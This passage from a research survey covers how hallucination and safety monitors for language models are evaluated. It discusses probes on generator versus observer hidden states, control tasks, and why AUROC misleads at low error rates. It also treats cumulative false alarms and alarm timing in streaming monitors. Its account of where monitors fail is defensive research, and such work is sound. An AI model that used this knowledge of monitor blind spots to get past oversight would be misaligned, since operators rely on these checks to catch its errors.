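OpenHalDet's models generated new responses to RAGTruth's inputs, while the human labels in the other study apply to the responses stored in the dataset. The two studies therefore evaluate detectors on different text, even though both use RAGTruth.

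Their labels also measure different things. RAGTruth's annotators marked spans that conflict with the source or have no basis in it, including subtle cases. If an otherwise accurate summary added an opening time that the source doesn't mention, an annotator would mark the addition, and the response would count as hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to mark a response correct if it aligns with an acceptable answer, and hallucinated if it introduces fabricated facts. Both instructions could apply to that summary, so its label would depend on which one the judge followed.

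Two of the other differences, the reversal of low scores and the sample size, can't explain much by themselves. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu had used OpenHalDet's rule for reversing low scores, SAPLMA's 0.46 would have become 0.54, still far below 0.70. They held out about 100 of their 500 responses for testing, so the 95% interval around MIND's score runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.63, which just reaches the lowest score in OpenHalDet. The interval for SAPLMA runs from about 0.34 to 0.58 and falls well short.

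In their HaluBench test, SAPLMA scored 0.91 with the same model, number of responses, classifier and 4-bit quantisation as on RAGTruth. Off-policy text, a small training set and low numerical precision therefore don't always make SAPLMA fail. They could still matter more on RAGTruth, where the signal may be weaker.

Perplexity is the most useful row in the table because the adaptation hardly affects it, as it has no classifier to retrain and no hidden states to pool. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call their version log-probability, but it ranks responses in the same order. Its score still falls to 0.52, from between 0.62 and 0.74, so at least part of the disagreement must come from the text, the labels or the model rather than from how either study rebuilt MIND and SAPLMA. The source of the text is a plausible cause, because perplexity reflects a model's confidence during generation only if that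 model wrote the answer. If another model wrote it, perplexity reflects only how improbable the wording is under the model scoring it.

The low perplexity score also makes MIND's score of 0.51 less surprising. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained MIND to recognise entropy, a measure of uncertainty, on data where the model's token probabilities barely separate the two kinds of response. SAPLMA's result needs another explanation, since both studies trained it on correctness labels.

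The mix of tasks may explain the gap in SAPLMA's scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as "news/QA", which may mean that it leaves out the data-to-text task. Dubanowska and colleagues found that SAPLMA did much better on all three tasks together than within any one of them. Its combined score was 0.75, close to its scores in OpenHalDet. If OpenHalDet includes all three tasks and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample doesn't, much of the gap could come from the task mix.

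### The same model on two other datasets

The RAGTruth results have no model in common, but both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA and HaluEval. With the model fixed, large gaps remain.

| Detector | TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues | TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu | HaluEval, Li and colleagues | HaluEval, Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
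| SEP | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

On TruthfulQA, the gap is 0.30 for MIND and 0.26 for SEP, but only 0.06 for SAPLMA. Of the three, only MIND and SEP were trained on different labels in the two studies. Li and colleagues trained both on correctness labels, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained both to predict a form of entropy. This suggests that the change in labels explains much of MIND's gap. But the comparison doesn't isolate the labels, because one study used the model's own answers and the other used ready-made correct and false answers. SAPLMA's gap is also wider with smaller models, at 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.19 for Qwen3-8B.

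On HaluEval, by contrast, SAPLMA's gap is 0.26 and perplexity's is 0.31, even though perplexity involves no training. The main cause must therefore be something that affects every detector, and the obvious candidates are the text and its labels. One study used Llama's own answers, labeled by GPT-4o-mini, while the other used HaluEval's ready-made answers.

The results on RAGTruth look more like those on HaluEval than those on TruthfulQA, because SAPLMA and perplexity both drop along with MIND. For MIND, the entropy-based labels probably add to the effect. We can't tell how much each cause contributes, since the response writer, the label source and the model all change together. To measure how much of the drop comes from scoring another model's text, Llama-3.3-70B would have to write its own responses to the same RAGTruth inputs, and annotators would have to label them by RAGTruth's rules.

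## Whether a detector reads the generator's own state or only the text

Researchers often take a probe's high score as evidence that a language model registers its own errors. That conclusion involves three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- *Decodability*: a classifier can predict the label from the hidden states.
- *Added information*: the states reveal something about the error that a competent reader couldn't work out from the same text.
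- *Use*: the model relies on this information when it writes.

The shortcut in RAGTruth's data-to-text task shows that one of these claims can be true without the others. A probe can partly predict the label by recognising the task, but the states add nothing because any reader can recognise the task from the prompt. Even if the model uses its representation of the task, it may do so only to choose a writing style.

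### What a control task can establish

Similar doubts arose earlier about probes for grammar. A probe that labels nouns and verbs might find parts of speech in the hidden states, or it might simply learn which words are usually verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, the *control task*. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one:

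1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label. "Walk" might become an adjective.
2. Relabel the whole dataset accordingly, so that "walk" is an adjective wherever it occurs.

A new probe then trains on the random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that is 97% accurate on real parts of speech could be memorising words if it is also 95% accurate on randomly assigned ones. Memorisation is a weaker explanation if its accuracy on the random ones is only 60%.

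Using random labels to test a probe assumes that success on them comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. The paper's own method was 74% accurate on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The method probably did well on random labels because hidden states encode which word the model is processing.

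Hallucination detectors need a different control, because a probe trained with a random label for each response would score about 0.5 on new responses whatever its capacity. A more useful control shuffles the real labels so that only a suspected shortcut still predicts them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher could do the same on RAGTruth by shuffling labels within each task.

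*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the property. High selectivity is evidence only that the property can be decoded from the states, not that the model uses it. A probe that detects answer length could be highly selective, because the states do encode length. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) is a common reference for the caution that a probe's success may reflect the probe's own capacity. It also cites *amnesic probing*, which tests whether the model uses a property by removing it from the states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

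### The observer test

As the earlier derivation showed, a causal model's hidden states depend only on the text x and the model's weights θ:

H = f(x, θ).

An outside reader has x but not the weights θ, which hold what the model learned in training, so an intrinsic signal has to come from θ. For example, it could indicate whether this particular model reliably stores the Eiffel Tower's opening date.

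An observer model processes the same text as the generator but has different weights. If a probe on the observer detects errors as well as a probe on the generator, the generator probe's score is not evidence of a signal intrinsic to the generator, because a capable model could match it from the text alone. A tie doesn't prove that the signal is absent, since the observer may encode more about the subject and so make up for the missing information. If the generator's probe does better, the observer may just be worse at interpreting the text. The test is most informative when the observers are at least as capable as the generator and both probes are trained on the same responses and labels.

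### Observers that check a response against its source

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski apply observers to RAGTruth, where the source documents are available:

1. The observer reads the documents, the question and the response in one pass and writes nothing.
2. Software averages the hidden states of the response's tokens at one layer near the middle of the model. It leaves out the source's tokens, which faithful and unfaithful responses to the same document share.
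3. It rescales the average and compresses it to 512 numbers.
4. A logistic regression converts these into the probability that some part of the response is unsupported.

They trained the probe on 15,090 responses and tested it on 2,700 others. The compression in step 3 limits memorisation. Without compression and with default settings, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B scored almost 1.00 on its training data but only 0.80 on the test data. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) solved the problem equally well.

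The probe's AUROC was 0.879 with the smallest observer, Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.894 with the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. The larger figure pools three tasks with hallucination rates from 18% to 64%, so part of it comes from telling the tasks apart. Within tasks, the probe scored 0.880 on data-to-text, 0.858 on questions and 0.838 on summaries, an average of 0.859. Scoring each task separately removed most of ReDeEP's apparent success but very little of this probe's. Response length also explains little of the score. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, and comparing only responses of similar length lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

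Rathmayr and colleagues also tested whether the probe needs training on a generator's responses to detect hallucinations in them. They removed one of the six generators from the training data and tested the probe on that generator's responses. With the size of the training set held constant, the average AUROC changed by less than 0.005. But RAGTruth has responses from all six generators to each document, so the probe had still been trained on the test documents. When they also removed those documents from the training data, the average change was −0.003, with a range of −0.018 to +0.013 across generators. They estimate that removing a generator lowers the AUROC by about 0.02 or less.

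This shows that the probe works on text from an unfamiliar model, at least among six models from 2023. A full observer test would also need a probe run on the generators' own states under the same conditions, which nobody did. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Outsiders can't access the states of two of the generators, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.80 on 450 test responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, using that model's own states. The Qwen2.5-14B observer scored 0.84 on what appear to be the same responses, since 50.2% are hallucinated in both studies. This rough comparison shows no advantage from using the generator's states, but it can't isolate their effect because the observer is newer and twice the size, and its probe was trained on six models' responses.

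The observer's probe misses some of the information in the text. Averaging its score with that of LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported passages, raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.924. If a generator probe beat the observer's by 0.03, its lead could therefore still come from information in the text rather than the generator's own state.

Asking the observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. Their hidden states therefore contain information that their direct answers don't reflect, which is a reason to distinguish information that can be decoded from a model from information the model uses. However, the comparison favoured the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the question was a single untuned prompt.

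Rathmayr and colleagues also list limits in the data. The training and test labels follow the same annotation rules, so the probe may have learned those rules as well as what counts as support. RAGTruth is also public and older than the observers, so their training data may have included it. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, but 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries.

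### Changing the state to test for use

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had already tried observer probing in *A Single Direction of Truth* when *Grounding Probes* presented it as new. Their probe uses an observer's hidden state at the final full stop of a text. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, it reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries, 5 to 8 points above the best baseline.

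These summaries are an easy test. GPT-4.1 models wrote both the supported and the false sentences, but under different instructions, so the probe may partly detect the style that each instruction produced. O'Neill and colleagues accept that this could inflate the scores. They also built ContraTales, short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 on these stories was 0.75, and 0.84 with the larger Gemma-2-27B. If half the endings are contradictions, a program that flags every story has an F1 of 0.67, so the smaller model's result is modest.

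Their more distinctive experiment tests for use. They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and took its weights w as a direction in the space of hidden states. As the same model began each news summary, they shifted its state at that layer along the direction:

h′ = h + α · w/‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and α sets the size and sign of the shift. GPT-4.1 then judged 128 summaries for each value of α.

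| Shift | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetitive summaries |
|---|---|---|
| α = +60 | 86% | under 5% |
| α = −60 | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but it may represent whether content is new or repeated, with hallucination rates changing as a side effect. A summary that repeats itself makes few new claims and so has fewer chances to be wrong. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a Gemma-2-9B probe over a million passages of ordinary text, repetitive passages consistently scored lowest. A large artificial shift along the direction also doesn't show that the model relies on it during normal generation.

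### Direct comparisons on closed-book questions

In a *closed-book* question, the model has no source document and must answer from memory. A reader has no source to check the answer against, so the generator's own state is more likely to give a detector information that the text doesn't.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared generator and observer probes using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each probe took a hidden state from the end of the question and predicted whether a target model would answer correctly. The generator probe used the target's own hidden state, and the observer probes used those of the other models. All were trained on labels for whether the target answered correctly.

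On the full test sets, using the target's own states gave almost no advantage. Gemma's probe led by about 0.02 on factual questions, but Gemma was also usually the best observer for the other two models, so it may just represent the questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an intrinsic signal. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. A probe on model B that perfectly predicted B's own success would therefore also be right about model A on about 80% of questions, without any information specific to A, and wrong on all the others. They therefore repeated the test on only the questions where the models disagreed, without retraining the probes.

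The table gives approximate AUROCs for TriviaQA, calculated from the gaps reported for each probe's best layer. This analysis also includes a larger observer, Qwen3-32B.

| Target model | All questions: own states | All questions: best observer | Disagreements: own states | Disagreements: best observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
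| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Probes on the target's own states do better on the disagreements, and this held for all three factual datasets in the main experiment. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from the model retrieving facts from memory. This is the best evidence here for an intrinsic signal, but the signal is weak, since the own-state probes are only slightly above chance on these questions.

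The test also exaggerates the practical benefit. On these questions, whatever an observer's probe has learned about the observer's own success predicts the wrong outcome for the generator, which lowers the probe's score. An operator also can't restrict a detector to these questions, because finding them requires graded answers from both models. The "about 5%" advantage that Ashuach and colleagues report is a fraction of the gap to a perfect score. The AUROC difference, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

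In mathematics, the target's own states had no advantage even on the disagreements, and on GSM1K, a set of school problems, the observers did better. The difficulty of a calculation seems to depend more on the problem than on the information stored in a particular model.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, also found no benefit from self-prediction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each of the two models would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen did better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the answers. When the predictor could see only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

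The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because two predictors that had learned nothing would also tie. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted "correct" would be right about 78% of the time.

Obeso and colleagues, who found that probes transferred well between models, also used closed-book long answers. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the answer, although they also had more trainable parameters. All the probes detected errors more easily in smaller models' answers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's answer may contain facts that a small detector's model hasn't learned, and that the detector can't distinguish these from inventions. On this account, the detector depends more on what its own model has learned than on the generator's state.

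### Errors that a model repeats consistently

If a model's uncertainty is the intrinsic signal, errors that it makes confidently should be hard to detect from its own states. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded a model's most likely answer to a question, then sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any differed. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

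They compared detectors on two sets for each model, one for each kind of error. Each set had equal numbers of errors and correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a dataset of science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the generator | 0.92 | 0.79 |
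| Probes on the generator and a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have the lowest possible entropy, so they can't score higher than correct answers if the same samples are used to identify the errors and to compute entropy. The probe's drop in performance is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the generator's hidden states alone may be insufficient to detect these errors. The hidden states still carry some signal about the errors, or at least about features of the question that correlate with them, since probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86 across four models.

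The second model works as an observer. It reads the question and the answer, and a separate probe on its states gives another score. The combined score is

(1 − λ) × generator's score + λ × second model's score,

with λ chosen on validation data. Tan and colleagues expected this to help because different models seldom share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same one.

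For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, they also scored each probe separately, which makes this a closed-book observer test with the answer visible.

| Second model | Generator only | Second model only | Combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

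Observers less than half the generator's size scored within about 0.01 of it, and the two large observers beat it. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the generator's score had no weight. The small observers did improve the result when combined with the generator. This could be because each model contributes something different, or just because averaging two imperfect probes cancels some of their random errors.

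These figures don't represent closed-book errors in general, because Tan and colleagues selected only errors on which the generator's answers never varied. This excluded the cases in which the generator's uncertainty would be most useful. Across all the models and both datasets, a second model raised the AUROC of such probes by an average of 0.06 on self-consistent errors and 0.03 on inconsistent ones, where there was less room to improve.

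### Why sources and closed books can give different answers

When a source document is available, the evidence needed to find an error is in the text. If the document gives 1889 and the response gives 1899, a careful reader can see the conflict without knowing the generator's state. That state might still show that the generator ignored the document, but an observer doesn't need to know why the response is wrong. We should therefore expect observers to do well on RAGTruth, and their strong results there are little evidence for or against an intrinsic signal.

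In a closed-book answer, a detector has to check the date against what the generator or an observer knows. An observer that knows the tower opened in 1889 can catch the error without access to the generator. If the question is about an obscure bridge and neither model knows the date, the observer can still infer from the question that an error is likely. Reading the generator's state helps most when the generator's memory differs from what the observer would expect, for instance because its training data happened to cover that bridge. Ashuach and colleagues found their small advantage on questions of roughly this kind. Mathematics is closed-book in form, but the problem contains what a reader needs to check the answer, so it behaves more like a task with a source.

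The two tasks may also call for different probes. Rathmayr and colleagues trained some observer probes to predict whether closed-book answers were correct, then tested them on RAGTruth. These probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on RAGTruth's own labels. Other differences between the probes explain part of the gap, but at least 0.08 remained after the researchers accounted for the largest of these differences.

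A detector can be useful without an intrinsic signal. The observer test is needed to find out whether a model represents its own errors, but an operator who wants to catch errors can use whichever detector finds them with an acceptable amount of compute. Even if an observer could do equally well, a probe on the generator may take less compute because the states are already there, while an observer needs an extra pass over the text. An observer also works when the generator's states are unavailable. On GPT-4's responses in RAGTruth, the observer probe had an AUROC of 0.81 without access to GPT-4's internals.

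## What offline scores leave out about a monitor in use

An operator who deploys a monitor has to pick one threshold and accept the errors it misses and the false alarms it raises. The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so it doesn't show how well the monitor performs at the chosen threshold. It also doesn't measure when an alarm comes or whether acting on it helps.

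### Equal AUROCs, different detectors

Suppose detector A scores 60% of hallucinated responses above every correct response but can't tell the other 40% from correct ones. Detector B scores 60% of correct responses below every hallucinated response but can't tell the other 40% from hallucinated ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

| False positives allowed | A detects | B detects |
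|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

An operator who wants to withhold answers automatically needs A. B is better as a first filter for human checkers who can tolerate many false alarms but no misses.

The ranking of real detectors can also change with the metric. On RAGTruth, the best observer probe in *Grounding Probes* has a higher AUROC than the text classifier LettuceDetect (0.894 vs. 0.864), but a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (0.763 vs. 0.792). Changing the threshold would raise the probe's F1 by at most 0.006, which isn't enough to close the gap.

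The AUROC doesn't change with the share of responses that are hallucinated, but it does change with the kinds of error among them. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models each question three times and sorted the wrongly answered questions into two groups. In "Ghost" cases, most of the samples give the same wrong answer. In "Flickering" cases, the wrong answers differ. If g is the share of Ghost cases among the errors, then

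overall AUROC = g × (AUROC on Ghost) + (1 − g) × (AUROC on Flickering).

They applied one simple detector, the amount of disagreement among the three answers, to all four models. Two of the models compare like this on TriviaQA:

| Model | Ghost share | AUROC on Ghost | AUROC on Flickering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Dream | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The detector does at least as well on LLaDA within each group, but its overall score is much lower because LLaDA repeats its mistakes more often. A benchmark score from one model can therefore mislead an operator who runs another. Some of the gap between the groups is circular, because agreement among the answers both defines the groups and determines how the detector rates them. When Darshan and colleagues kept the groups but used measures of overall wording or meaning instead, the gap shrank to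 between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

### The same threshold at a different error rate

Operators often care most about *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. If a share π of responses is hallucinated, and the detector flags a share R of these and a share F of the correct ones, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Take a detector that catches 90% of hallucinated responses and flags 5% of correct ones. For 2,000 responses:

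| | Half hallucinated | One in twenty hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 95% | 49% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in both columns. Benchmarks often contain about equal numbers of correct and hallucinated responses, while a good model in ordinary use may make far fewer errors.

In Ant Group's online safety test, the monitors SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream were both 98.7% accurate on Ling-3.0-flash's answers to one set of questions, but their F1 scores were 0.54 and 0.26. Most of the answers were harmless, so a monitor could miss many of the harmful ones and still be right nearly every time.

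A change in the error rate also alters what a score means. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate probabilities when 35% of responses are hallucinated. If the rate changes from π to π′ and the detector otherwise behaves the same, the odds of an error at any given score become

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

At a 10% error rate, a score of 0.5 then corresponds to a 17% probability that the response is wrong. An operator who wants to flag only responses that are more likely wrong than right would have to raise the threshold to about 0.83.

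*Grounding Probes* reports a much lower F1 for two generators that hallucinate less often. Across all six generators in RAGTruth, 34.9% of test responses are hallucinated, and the probe's F1 is 0.763. At the same threshold, its F1 is about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated in 9.3% and 10.2% of responses.

The lower share of hallucinated responses probably accounts for most of that fall. If we assume the probe caught 80% of hallucinated responses overall, an F1 of 0.763 would imply a false-positive rate of 16%. With both rates fixed, lowering the share of hallucinated responses to 10% would reduce the F1 to about 0.49. The rest could come from the probe ranking responses less accurately, since its AUROC is only 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

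The baseline for F1 also depends on the error rate. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.52 on the full test set and 0.18 on these two generators, so 0.40 is better than it looks. The paper advises anyone whose error rate differs from RAGTruth's to set a new threshold. That requires labelled responses from the model in use, and if one response in ten is wrong, an operator must label about 1,000 to find 100 errors.

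### Twenty errors in 1,161 peer reviews

Errors can be much rarer than one in ten. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a text judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, to detect claims in scientific peer reviews that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support. Another program had inserted errors into the training reviews. The researchers then tested the detector on human-written reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference. Two experts had checked 1,161 of these against the papers, without using any detector's output, and found errors in 20.

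The published counts divide the 1,161 reviews into 20 with an error and 1,141 without, so the false-positive rate is per review. The detector flagged all 20 reviews with an error and 22.1% of those without, which makes 252 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 20/272, or 7.4%.

| Detector | Reviews with errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 | 7% |
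| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 | 85% |

On a test set where about half the reviews contained an inserted error, the same trained detector had a precision of 87% and caught 85% of the errors. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 13%. At the natural error rate of 1.7%, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 10%. Most of the drop from 87% to 7% therefore comes from errors being rare, and a smaller part from the higher false-positive rate on real reviews.

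Lin and colleagues present the detector as a first filter, and the result is reasonable for that purpose because a person would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and still find every error. But software that deleted every flagged review would remove more than twelve sound reviews for each faulty one. In a separate check of 200 consecutive flags on NeurIPS reviews, experts confirmed only 11. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

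Twenty errors are also too few to measure the detection rate well. A detector that catches all 20 could have a true rate as low as 83%, so we can't conclude from this test that the trained Qwen3-32B misses fewer errors than Claude. But the difference in false alarms, 252 against 3, is too large to be due to chance.

### Many chances to raise a false alarm

A static probe can wrongly flag a correct response only once, but a monitor has a new chance at every check. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% at each of 31 checks, and the checks are independent, the share of correct responses flagged at least once is

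1 − 0.99³¹ = 0.27, or 27%.

If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per check, it has an 87% chance of flagging a correct response at least once over 200 independent checks. To flag no more than 5% of correct responses over the same number of checks, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per check.

In practice the checks aren't independent, because neighbouring ones use almost the same text. A monitor that wrongly flags a passage at one token will probably flag it at the next. If all 31 checks always agreed, the cumulative false-positive rate would stay at 1%, and it can't exceed 31% however the checks are related. The actual rate has to be measured on whole responses, and it will usually be higher for long answers than for short ones.

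Stored responses are enough to measure the cumulative false-positive rate if the monitor is passive and the text is on-policy. A monitor raises at least one alarm during a response exactly when its maximum score passes the threshold, so the rate is the share of correct responses whose maximum score passes the threshold. A false-positive rate for single tokens, or for the mean score, can't replace it.

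Ant Group reports false-alarm rates for SingProbe's safety score. Two Ling models answered questions from five ordinary datasets on subjects such as school mathematics and programming, and the maximum score wrongly flagged 0.04% of the smaller model's answers and 0.01% of the larger model's. Such low rates will be harder to reach with hallucination monitors. SingProbe separates harmful from harmless responses with an AUROC of about 0.97, but hallucinated from correct ones with only about 0.80.

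### When the alarm comes

Suppose a 100-token answer has only one error, which begins at token 60. One monitor raises its first alarm at token 64, and another at token 10. A test with one label per response counts both as correct detections. But if the software stops the answer at the first alarm, the second monitor's alarm cuts off 50 tokens of correct text.

Researchers can separate these cases with measures of timing:

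- *Detection delay* is the number of tokens from the start of the error to the first alarm, here 4 for the first monitor.
- *Silence on a correct prefix* is the share of responses in which the monitor raises no alarm before the error begins.
- The *cumulative false-positive rate* covers responses that contain no error at all.

Average detection delay, miss rate and false-positive rate are not informative alone. A monitor that detects only the most obvious errors may have a short average delay because the average leaves out the errors it misses. Lowering the threshold also shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison of delays holds the cumulative false-positive rate constant.

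An alarm at token 10 could also be a forecast, if something in the model's state already makes a later error likely. To tell a forecast from a false alarm, a researcher needs to know how often the monitor raises an alarm on the same opening when the continuation is correct.

SingStreamBench, which Ant Group built for safety monitors, contains pairs of roughly this kind. Its designers had noticed that in most existing datasets, harmful responses turn harmful almost at once. A monitor could then score well by reacting to the question or to the first few words. They built the benchmark as follows:

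1. Three language models checked stored questions and responses from public datasets, and the designers kept only those whose safety label all three accepted.
2. Models wrote variations. Some harmful questions received a polite refusal. Some harmful responses gained a harmless introduction, and some harmful questions now appeared among harmless ones.
3. One of those three models, Kimi-K2.6, then read each response one sentence at a time, always together with everything before it. The first sentence that made the text unsafe marked the onset.
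4. For some responses with a safe opening, a model wrote a safe continuation of the same opening.

The main version has 210 manually verified examples, and a larger one has 2,428. Ant Group scored monitors by response AUROC, which compares the maximum score in each response with one label for the whole response, and by token AUROC, which compares each token's score with that token's label. The monitors below all read Ling-3.0-flash and trained on the same data. Ant Group rebuilt the methods from Alibaba's Kelp and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++.

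| Training method | Response AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.994 | 0.909 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| Equal weight for every token | 0.968 | 0.918 |

Kelp ranks first when each response has one label and last when each token has its own. A developer who chose among these monitors by response score would therefore pick the worst one at locating the harmful text. Token AUROC doesn't measure delay, because it pools tokens from all the responses and uses no threshold, but researchers could calculate delays from the recorded onsets.

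The same design could work for hallucinations. An annotator would mark the first sentence that makes the answer false, and a model would write a correct continuation of the same opening. One new difficulty is that annotators may have to research an obscure date, whereas they rarely need research to judge whether a sentence is harmful. A reasoning model may also correct its own mistake, as in the chains that Lu and colleagues studied, so annotators would need to mark where an error ends as well as where it starts. Finally, labels that place the start of an error at the beginning of a sentence are too coarse for a monitor that should react to the wrong date itself.

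### An early-warning detector with a 30% limit

Darshan and colleagues report both timing and a cumulative false-positive rate for hallucinations. Their online detector watches LLaDA, a diffusion model. It starts from a masked draft and fills in the answer over 128 steps, in an order that need not run from left to right. At 31 checkpoints along the way, the detector computes 36 numbers:

- 12 measure how well several parallel attempts at the same question agree.
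- 9 describe when the model commits to its answer tokens and how confident it is at that point.
- 10 describe the question.
- 5 describe the text so far.

A logistic regression turns these into a score. The threshold lets the detector flag at most 30% of correctly answered questions over the whole process. If the checks were independent, that would be a false-alarm rate of 1.1% per checkpoint.

| Dataset | Errors detected | Median step of detection (of 128) | Detected, Ghost | Detected, Flickering |
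|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66% | 28 | 58% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 24 | 63% | 85% |
| PopQA | 88% | 8 | 84% | 94% |

To check for look-ahead, they overwrote every step after each checkpoint with noise and computed the features again. None of the features changed, so the early warnings don't depend on later steps.

The warnings come early, but a 30% false-alarm rate is high. LLaDA answered 50% to 72% of the questions wrongly, so precision is still 69% to 86% if the detector uses its full allowance of false alarms. For a model that was wrong on one question in ten, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 20% to 25%.

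An alarm at step 8 also comes so early that it may depend largely on the question. Seo and colleagues found that a classifier given only the question can often predict an error, and an operator could run such a classifier before generation starts. The steps can't be compared with tokens in an ordinary model, since reaching step 28 of 128 doesn't mean that 22% of the answer is finished. Darshan and colleagues warn that a small classifier doesn't prove that the method uses little compute overall, because the method needs several generations for every question.

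### When an alarm changes the text

A replay is accurate only up to a monitor's first intervention. If the monitor rejects a token and the model chooses another, the rest of the stored response and its label no longer apply. The replay can't show whether the replacement was right, whether a new error followed, or how many more alarms the monitor would have raised.

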